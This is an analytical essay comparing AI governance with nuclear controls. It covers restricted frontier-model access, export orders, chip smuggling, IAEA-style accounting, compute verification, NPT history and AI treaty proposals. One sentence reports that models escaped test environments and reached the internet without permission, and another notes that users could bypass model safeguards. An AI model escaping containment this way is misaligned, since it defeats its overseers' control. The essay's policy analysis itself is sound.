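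The 11 outside launch partners were all based in the United States and included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Everyone else had to wait, including most of the world's banks, hospitals and governments. They could still benefit, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw, its customers in Brazil get the repair too. Like a gift of money, Glasswing offered outsiders the results of the technology without access to it.

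Fixes have come slowly. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But in November the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw on machines that nobody has updated, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox demonstrated.

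In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in additional countries, and said all customers would have Mythos-class models within weeks (9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026)). On 9 June, after the public had waited about nine weeks, it released Claude Fable 5, which passed some risky requests to a weaker model.

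Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, was among the companies that had warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

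About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had made no exception for allies, and neither had the McMahon Act for Britain in 1946. Anthropic's foreign customers waited less than three weeks for Fable 5, far less than the twelve years Britain waited for Congress to change its mind.

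At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had been picking the customers for Mythos since April, so they would have been selected with or without the government, but a company at least has a commercial reason to serve foreigners.

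Rivals immediately advertised an alternative. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with a promise of borderless access, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, offered its customers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three as responses to the order, but models can't be trained overnight, so the order could have influenced at most the timing and the slogans.

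Mythos Preview was exceptional only briefly. OpenAI released the roughly comparable GPT-5.5 in the same month, and later in the year anyone could download GLM-5.3, the model that broke into Firefox. Epoch AI judged in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic still reserves its Mythos models for vetted organisations, but a new one is worth reserving only if it is better than the last. Anthropic had said only that withholding Mythos Preview would give defenders time to prepare, and it gave them some months.

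### Why anyone shares

A supplier's motives are easier to judge from what it gives away, who receives it, and what it does when its own position changes than from its speeches.

The American motive is the easiest to identify, because officials state it. The Commerce Department, quoting an under secretary, says it wants the next generation of AI infrastructure abroad to be "built on American technology, standards, and values". It also wants to win buyers from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. American companies, for their part, need foreign customers to help pay for research. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) notes that Washington paid for 65 per cent of American research and development in 1960 and only 19 per cent in 2024. The government could keep the bomb to itself because it was the only customer, but if it stopped AI companies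 from selling abroad, it would reduce the income that pays for their lead.

Such sales also make buyers dependent on the supplier, and a government may want that dependence for its own sake. But a supplier that exploits it too often may lose its buyers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June order showed foreign governments and businesses that relying on American AI is a risk. One 18-day interruption will not drive many of them away from the best models, but a second or third might.

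The Chinese releases look more generous, because the weights are free. They also help companies that are behind, since free models cut into the income that the leader needs to stay ahead. A simpler explanation is that Chinese companies are short of chips and could not serve the whole world from their own data centres. Giving away the weights lets foreign users run the models on their own computers. Unlike generosity, both of these motives would weaken if China caught up and had chips to spare.

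China's conduct in technologies it already leads suggests how it might act if it led in AI. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it put export controls on them in response to American tariffs. China thus restricts exports of a product it dominates, as the United States does with chips. Meta was behind OpenAI when it championed open models, and Russia was even further behind when Putin offered to share AI. Attitudes to sharing seem to depend more on who is ahead than on nationality or ideology.

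There are exceptions. Anthropic was at the frontier when it helped pay for its partners' search for flaws, and some of Xi's training places will help people who could never have afforded them. A poor country needn't refuse a useful gift because the giver is selfish, but it has reason to ask what it will be left with when the giver's interests change.

When Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it because the government wanted them to buy Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than anything they could get at home. Most other countries have no chip industry to protect, so they take what they can from both China and the United States. Brazil has joined WAICO, and Rio's city government has its own model built on Qwen. But the best chips for running it are American, and since November exporting them to Brazil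 has required a licence from Washington.

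## Can AI be controlled by the methods used for nuclear material?

Export licences for chips work on the same principle as most nuclear controls. Competent physicists have been able to work out the basic design of a bomb for decades, so nuclear controls concentrate on the material needed to build one. Chips are the obvious thing to control in AI. They are easier to count than plutonium, but an inspector learns much less from counting them about what their owner is doing.

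### How inspectors keep track of bomb material

Making fissile material requires industrial-scale facilities. To produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade, a country needs about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, more than 99 per cent of which ends up as waste. The enrichment takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. An early centrifuge of the type Khan's network sold manages roughly one unit a year, so the country would need more than 5,000 machines running for a year. To get plutonium, it would need a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant. Both materials are radioactive, so an inspector with the right detector can often measure them without opening the container.

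The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, defines one as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more). Bombs can be made with less. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the American government has since disclosed that 4 can be enough.

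Safeguards start with a declaration. A state tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where the material is and how each plant works. The operator divides the plant into areas, keeps a ledger for each, and at intervals measures everything in the area to close the books. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms calls any discrepancy "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

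Suppose a large reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. It should have 600 left, but the operator finds only 560. The missing 40 kilograms would be enough for five bombs. But if the plant's measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent of the plutonium passing through it, or 80 kilograms, inspectors cannot tell whether any was stolen. In 2003 Japan announced that its accounts for the Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kilograms short after 25 years of operation. It attributed most of the difference to plutonium in the waste and to overestimates of how much had arrived.

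Reactors are much easier to inspect, because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras over storage ponds record whether anyone has moved the fuel. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

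Inspectors have to visit often enough to catch a theft before the thief can finish a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. An IAEA (2025) report says the agency reminded Iran of this goal on 30 July 2025 and told it that a check was overdue. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. Azatutyun, the Armenian service of Radio Free Europe, reported that a year later the agency still could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The agency's last figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and Iran had already done nearly all the work of enriching it to weapons grade. The agency can track material only while its inspectors have access, although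 a government that denies them access also alerts other countries.

Accounting for declared material does not reveal material that a state has hidden. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. These states also report on uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that involves no nuclear material, and they let inspectors into other buildings at a day's notice or less. The inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which a laboratory can test for invisible specks of uranium. Using such evidence, the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It could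 not establish whether the nuclear material involved was still outside safeguards.

### Chips in place of uranium

In AI, a finished model's weights are the closest thing to a finished bomb, but material accounting cannot protect them. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte. About 13 H100 chips have enough memory to hold it, and they fit in two ordinary servers.

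Many researchers therefore want to control the chips used for training. As Hatz reports, Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the most developed case for this, arguing that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They accepted that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights could undermine controls on hardware.

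Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium in solution because inspectors can count them one by one, like fuel assemblies, using serial numbers and with no measurement error. Nvidia now sells racks of 72 chips, so a data centre with 500,000 chips would have about 7,000 racks. Sealing them would be a big job but not an unreasonable one for an agency that already checks 24,000 seals a year.

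A seal on a rack of AI chips would prove much less than a seal on a drum of plutonium. Plutonium can't be made into a bomb while it stays in the drum, so an intact seal is enough to show that it hasn't been. Chips keep computing inside a sealed rack, and they may be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

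Civilian demand makes AI harder to control than nuclear material. Few civilian users need highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, so inspectors who find either have good reason to investigate. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that AI has no such line between peaceful and military use, since a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how clear the line is for nuclear material when they say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, because France reprocesses fuel for its power stations. Even so, civilian users such as hospitals may well want AI chips but have no use for plutonium.

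AI chips become obsolete quickly, which helps governments control them. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a stolen kilogram remains dangerous for thousands of years. A smuggled chip loses most of its value within about five years as it wears out and faster ones appear. A country that has evaded chip controls once therefore has to keep evading them, and a government that enforces them badly for a while can partly recover by enforcing them well later.

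A single chip is practically undetectable from outside, but a large number of them in one place can be detected. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 145,000 of them need about 200 megawatts, which requires a substation and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Whether this helps to control AI depends on how many chips a dangerous model requires.

### A quantity that keeps shrinking

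A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025, would need about 145,000 H100 chips to finish in 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-managed run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so one chip gets through about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Colossus 2 could finish the run in 12 days, while Huawei's Horinger site would take about six months.

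Better algorithms reduce the number. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every 8 months since 2012, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. If those rates continued, the number of H100s needed to match the original model in 100 days would fall like this:

| Time after the original run | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
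|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 145,000 | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| 1 year | 80,000 | 51,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 years | 44,000 | 18,000 | 5,200 |
| 3 years | 24,000 | 6,400 | 1,000 |

The slower columns may be more accurate for a follower with few chips because, as Davidson observed, some techniques help large runs far more than small ones. But the follower could distil the original model. Newer chips are also faster, so a control on the number of chips would have to keep adjusting for their speed.

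There has been no comparable drop in the plutonium needed for a bomb. Going from the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb to 4 cuts the amount by a third. A rule based on 8 kilograms still makes sense after decades, while one based on 145,000 chips would be far too loose within two years.

Controls on chips therefore cannot keep a given capability scarce for long. After three years at the middle rate, inspectors would have to find a cluster drawing about 9 megawatts, and many ordinary data centres are larger. Limiting the most capable models of the day is more realistic, because they still need the largest clusters. It would also give governments time to prepare before smaller clusters could produce the same capability. Fixing software in that time helps against hacking, but it is less clear what a country would do with two or three years' warning of a model that could help design biological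 weapons.

### What export controls have achieved so far

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring companies to get a licence to sell China chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips whose slower connections put them just under the limit. DeepSeek then trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The United States changed the limits in October 2023 to cover these chips, and Nvidia designed another, the H20, to fit the new rules.

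In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control chip exports to almost the whole world. Its "diffusion rule" divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy nearly as many chips as they liked, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Most of the rest faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, though trusted companies had ways to get more. According to the table's middle column, 50,000 chips would be about enough to reproduce a leading model a year late. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by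 treating them as second-class.

Policy on sales to China changed just as quickly. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, which in effect stopped sales. It reversed this in July, and in December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much better H200 if the government got a quarter of the revenue. Nuclear suppliers have made exceptions for favoured customers, such as India, but they have not allowed the sale of enrichment plants to a rival in return for a share of the revenue.

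AI chips are also smuggled. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That December, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, partly by replacing the labels with those of an invented company. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.

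If the middle estimate is right, smugglers delivered about as many chips in a year as the example's training run would need, although the chips went to many different buyers. The largest known seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium, in Prague and St Petersburg in 1994, were about 3 kilograms each, far short of one significant quantity. Seizures reveal only the thefts that failed, but the difference between chip smuggling and uranium theft is still very large. Customs officers see shipments of computer equipment every day, and a chip dealer who breaks the law risks much less than a plutonium thief.

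Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without moving them. Export law traditionally applies to goods that cross a border, and a company in Shanghai that rents a data centre in Malaysia imports nothing. Enriched uranium cannot be used remotely in this way to set off a bomb. Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access was meant to close this gap. Experts thought it closed a significant loophole that had given access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips, according to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies rent more than a fifth of their computing power abroad, so the rule could matter more than catching smugglers. Its success will depend on whether cloud companies can identify Chinese developers that rent through firms registered elsewhere.

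Chip controls have been leaky and inconsistent, and it is too early to judge the latest one. Controls meant to slow a rival can still help when some chips get through, because a developer who has to buy from smugglers pays more, gets no repairs, and will struggle to assemble 100,000 identical chips in one place. An agreement that banned all training above a certain size could not tolerate such leaks, because one hidden cluster might be enough to break it.

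### How to check a limit on compute

Such an agreement would also require each side to verify that the other was complying. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that people who borrow from nuclear practice for this purpose tend to confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA inspects a country's civilian nuclear programme to check that it is really civilian. Under arms control treaties, rivals check that each other's weapons stay within agreed limits. A limit on American and Chinese training runs would have more in common with arms control, and neither country would accept being the only one inspected.

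Rivals have often banned only what they could check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the test-ban negotiations of early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors and the Soviet Union would allow only three. That summer they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground. An AI agreement might similarly cover only huge data centres. Satellites can already find these, but they cannot count the chips inside.

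A register of chips would improve on that. Makers would report each chip they sold, and owners would report where each one was. Inspectors would not need to see them all. If a register lists a million chips and somebody has diverted 1,000, an inspector who asks to see 3,000 chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one that is missing, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. To detect the diversion of 145,000 chips with the same confidence, an inspector would need to ask for only about 20. Sampling can detect the diversion only of chips on the register, however, and millions of chips are already in use, many with no reliable record of who has them. Chinese factories would also have to report their production.

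Software could confirm roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds there and back, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, and would have to extract the chip's secret key to answer from somewhere else. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could help locate its chips, so this method is close to ready, at least for owners who agree to use it.

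Checking what chips are computing is much harder. In one proposed method, a developer saves the model's weights at regular points during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file and of the training data. The inspectors later repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training on chips they trust and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. If the developer has lied about the work, the weights will not match.

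With enough of these checks, inspectors could draw up something like a material balance. A site with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days available in 100 days. If the developer can account for 9.5 million of them, half a million are missing. That is about 3 per cent of the 14.5 million chip-days needed for the example's training run. A gap of that size might be tolerable at one site but not at thirty, where the missing chip-days would be enough for a full run. As at Tokai, the inspectors would have to decide how large a discrepancy was suspicious.

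Researchers have tested parts of this on small models, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier training run. Chips don't always round numbers in the same order, so honestly repeating the training can give slightly different weights. The inspectors would also need a secure computer that neither side could tamper with, and companies would worry about exposing their most valuable secrets to it. Another proposal is to build chips that cannot work together in large numbers without a licence. Designing and producing them would take years, the old chips would remain in use, and an owner with a laboratory could try to disable the restriction.

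Arms control offers an encouraging precedent for intrusive checks. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors were stationed at the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Votkinsk factory made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans installed a machine to X-ray what left the factory. Hickey (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from the treaty that AI agreements will depend on making permitted systems easier to distinguish from restricted ones. The two missiles at least had different dimensions, whereas permitted and forbidden AI training may run on identical chips and differ only in how long it runs or what data it uses.

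Direct inspection may reduce the need for new technology. AI Frontiers, which published *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), has also published an essay making the opposite kind of case, that the United States and China could simply give auditors comprehensive access to their main AI companies. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic suggest that outsiders can learn a good deal this way. But Anthropic invited METR and redacted much of what METR found, and a Chinese inspector in San Francisco would get less cooperation. Auditors would also miss any secret government laboratory they didn't know existed, a problem the Additional Protocol was meant to solve for uranium.

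Baker (2023), also in Hatz's review, is fairly optimistic and argues that the difficulties could shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. This seems right for the largest clusters but doubtful for the smaller ones that will be sufficient as algorithms improve. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, so good methods alone may not produce an agreement.

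### The dispute over the comparison

Academics were arguing about the comparison well before any of these methods were close to being used. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejected it within a year of ChatGPT's release, when Sam Altman and others were calling for an international agency like the IAEA. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the fullest case against the comparison in their AI Frontiers essay of June 2025. Horowitz had compared AI to electricity in 2018.

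They repeat that AI's strategic value rises gradually, and also argue that AI is too broad for nuclear-style control. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses almost everywhere. They also describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something others can't get without them. In their view, uranium and plutonium meet that condition and nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, China may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. If models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have little reason to stockpile the restricted chips.

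The argument is strong as a forecast for the next ten or twenty years, and the shrinking number of chips supports it. It is weaker as a contrast with nuclear technology. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lack the ability to enrich it. That ability also spread, through Khan's network, yet suppliers have still slowed its spread for half a century. Advanced chipmaking is harder to copy than a 1970s centrifuge. The main difference is that enrichment has remained necessary for a uranium bomb, while nobody knows how many advanced chips a dangerous model will need in 2035.

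Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for particular industries, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they think work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from this. Klyman and Piliero similarly favour limits on behaviour. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union could not prevent each other from having warships, but in 1972 they agreed on rules to keep those ships from colliding. Both suggestions make sense for systems that many countries already have, but they would do little about a state that secretly trained a far more powerful model, which is what most worries supporters of nuclear-style controls.

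Nuclear specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche made a different objection in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026. In the Russian version published by Minval, they accept that the nuclear record can inspire AI policy but say that its admirers overstate its success. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland found theirs too expensive. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. They also credit Israel's air strikes with helping to stop Iraq and Syria. Iraq is a poor example, because after Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded the secret programme that inspectors found ten years later.

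If Panda and LaRoche are right, copying nuclear inspections without the pressure behind them would achieve much less than people expect. Safeguards still helped, since a government cannot put pressure on a programme it does not know about. It is harder to answer their point that nuclear controls followed Hiroshima, whereas AI has not yet caused a disaster that would make people accept burdensome restrictions. Several companies have recently reported that their models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed officials in Washington but did little damage, and Panda and LaRoche doubt that others like them will keep up political pressure for long.

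Hatz defends the comparison while conceding most of these differences. She reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them use that history for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence and adapt them where AI differs. Others look for warnings, and a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can be as instructive as one that would work. The history also makes radical ideas more credible, because governments once seriously discussed handing all dangerous atomic work to an international authority.

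This is persuasive up to a point, but Hatz included only works that set out to learn something from the nuclear case, so her sample was likely to contain people who had found it useful. A comparison can also suggest the wrong ideas. The phrase "Manhattan Project" did as much to make a race respectable as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report did to make international control respectable. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from a Finnish research institute, says the history of arms races can serve as a warning that unrestrained competition spreads unsafe technology, but that depends on which part of the history people remember.

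Panda and LaRoche think governments should first learn to control AI at home, according to the notes to their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026). The nuclear system supports their view, because the IAEA checks accounts that operators keep and national authorities submit. No country yet keeps comparable accounts of its AI chips and the work they do, so international inspectors would have none to check.

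## Could states strike an AI bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Governments would have to agree on limits before anyone could inspect AI chips, and the NPT shows that they sometimes accept very unequal limits. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while all the other members promised not to acquire any. More than 180 countries accepted those terms, mostly for reasons other than fairness.

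### Why countries accepted the NPT

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty. By the mid-1960s each could destroy the other's cities even after being struck first, so neither had much hope of winning a nuclear war. Every additional nuclear country would make such a war harder to avoid. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb, and China's test in 1964 had alarmed the United States. To get an agreement, Washington dropped a plan for a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with West Germans among the crews, and Moscow stopped objecting to the American bombs already in Western Europe.

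According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on its unequal terms and think the NPT became possible only because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other. This mutual vulnerability explains why the United States and the Soviet Union could agree, but not why so many countries without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty.

Most of those countries could not have built a bomb soon, so they gave up little and gained a promise that their neighbours would not build one either. The most capable had American protection, but West Germany still did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan until 1976. For countries without such an ally, the UN Security Council passed a resolution in June 1968. It recognised that the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear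 country with nuclear weapons, but any of those members could veto such action. India, which had fought a war with China six years earlier, abstained on the resolution and never joined the treaty.

The non-nuclear countries also got the promises of peaceful technology and disarmament talks, and they won some concessions, including an initial term of 25 years and the right to leave with three months' notice. Some industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not American ones. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian plants to inspectors too. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

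### What the treaty has achieved

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. There were four then and there are nine now: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

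The comparison with Kennedy's forecast overstates the treaty's effect, because he was describing what might happen if nobody acted. Many countries would have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty, since bombs are expensive and allies offered protection. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the NPT with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This is plausible if that role includes helping other countries apply pressure. When Washington pressured Taiwan or South Korea, it could point to the promise they had made by signing the treaty.

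Some countries that gave up weapons have reason to regret it. Ukraine handed the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia after Russia, Britain and the United States assured it in 1994 that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Any government that considers renouncing a powerful AI system in return for promises will probably think of Ukraine.

Complaints about the treaty most often concern the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,300 today, though the number is rising again as China builds more (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Most of the reduction came after the Cold War, through agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of those, New START, expired in February 2026. In 2017, frustrated non-nuclear countries negotiated a separate treaty that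 bans nuclear weapons. About 75 countries have joined it, none of them nuclear-armed.

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without an agreed document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities had been removed. Members failed to agree even though the drafters had already weakened the wording on the nuclear powers' obligations, according to IPS News. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament.

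It was the third failure in a row. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Kimball (2026) concludes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that countries still support the treaty strongly in words but do too little to carry it out. Even so, the treaty stays in force without an agreed document, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Members that feel cheated over disarmament still benefit when their neighbours don't build nuclear weapons.

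### What the AI proposals would exchange

Several proposals borrow parts of this arrangement for AI. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the IAEA. In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on the Windfall Clause, proposed "Chips for Peace". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a worldwide limit on training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) relies on deterrence. Ferguson wants the United States and China to act together against everyone else.

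| Proposal | Who gives up what | Who receives what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Non-nuclear countries give up the bomb; the five promise disarmament talks | Peaceful technology and neighbours' restraint | The IAEA, mostly in non-nuclear countries |
| Chips for Peace | Members regulate their frontier developers, and the leaders share benefits | Members and poorer countries gain from AI | Mainly each member's own regulators |
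| An agency like the IAEA | Developers of the most powerful AI accept inspections and limits | Everyone gets some protection from unsafe AI | International inspectors |
| Global compute regime | Everyone gives up training above a ceiling | The same protection | Auditors, using a register of chips |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each great power gives up trying to gain sole control of superintelligence | Its rivals leave its data centres alone | Rival intelligence services |
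| Ferguson's regime | The United States and China keep their strongest models from others | Less danger of war and misuse | Left open |

O'Keefe named his plan after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold chips and other essential inputs from nonmembers. The restrictions would give outsiders a reason to join and would keep developers from moving abroad to escape the rules. The United States and its allies could start without China because they already control the best chips. But China would see little difference between this plan and the export controls it already faces. Hatz also notes the criticism that a club of advanced countries could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear system has done. Poorer countries would also have to trust the leaders to deliver the benefits, and the history of the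 NPT's disarmament promise gives them little reason to do so.

An agency like the IAEA would put inspectors into any AI project above a certain level of compute or capability. They could demand audits, test whether a system met safety standards and restrict its use. The IAEA spends most of its effort on countries that have promised not to build bombs, and the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons programmes out of its reach. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers' own projects, because the most dangerous ones would probably be in the United States and China. Johnson's offer of 1967 suggests that a powerful country may accept inspectors in its civilian plants when they threaten nothing it cares about, but Anthropic's training methods are far more sensitive than an ordinary American power reactor was.

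In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a gentler version, in which an agency would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, much as international aviation auditors examine how well a government supervises its airlines. Member countries could ban imports of AI products from uncertified countries or exports of chips to them. This would work only if the largest markets took part.

Al Ramiah and colleagues go much further. They want to limit the computing power that any developer can use for training, with chips that enforce the limit themselves, a worldwide chip register, checks on buyers and production quotas. They compare the system to taxation, in which a government writes the rules, withholds some tax before people are paid, and audits them afterwards. They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling. About 2,900 H100s could do that much training in 100 days,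 but the largest known runs of 2025 used roughly 50 times as much computation, so the ceiling would stop frontier training as companies now practise it.

A fixed ceiling would become too loose as algorithms improve, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise it. The panel could test models broadly and lower the ceiling when a smaller run performed as well as an older, larger one. The method is sensible, but each revision would forbid runs that had been legal the year before, even for companies that had already bought the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware for the scheme is not ready, and they do not assume that governments have the will to adopt it.

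### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They argue that if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage the project. The rivals might corrupt a training run through hacking, cut the power to a data centre or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Expecting this, no country would try. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, and strengthening the American economy and its supply of chips.

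The strategy resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack, which everyone can see. Here it would have to sabotage a rival that has done nothing except train a model, whose purpose may still be unclear. In this respect the strategy is closer to the military analyst George Fielding Eliot's 1949 proposal that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants.

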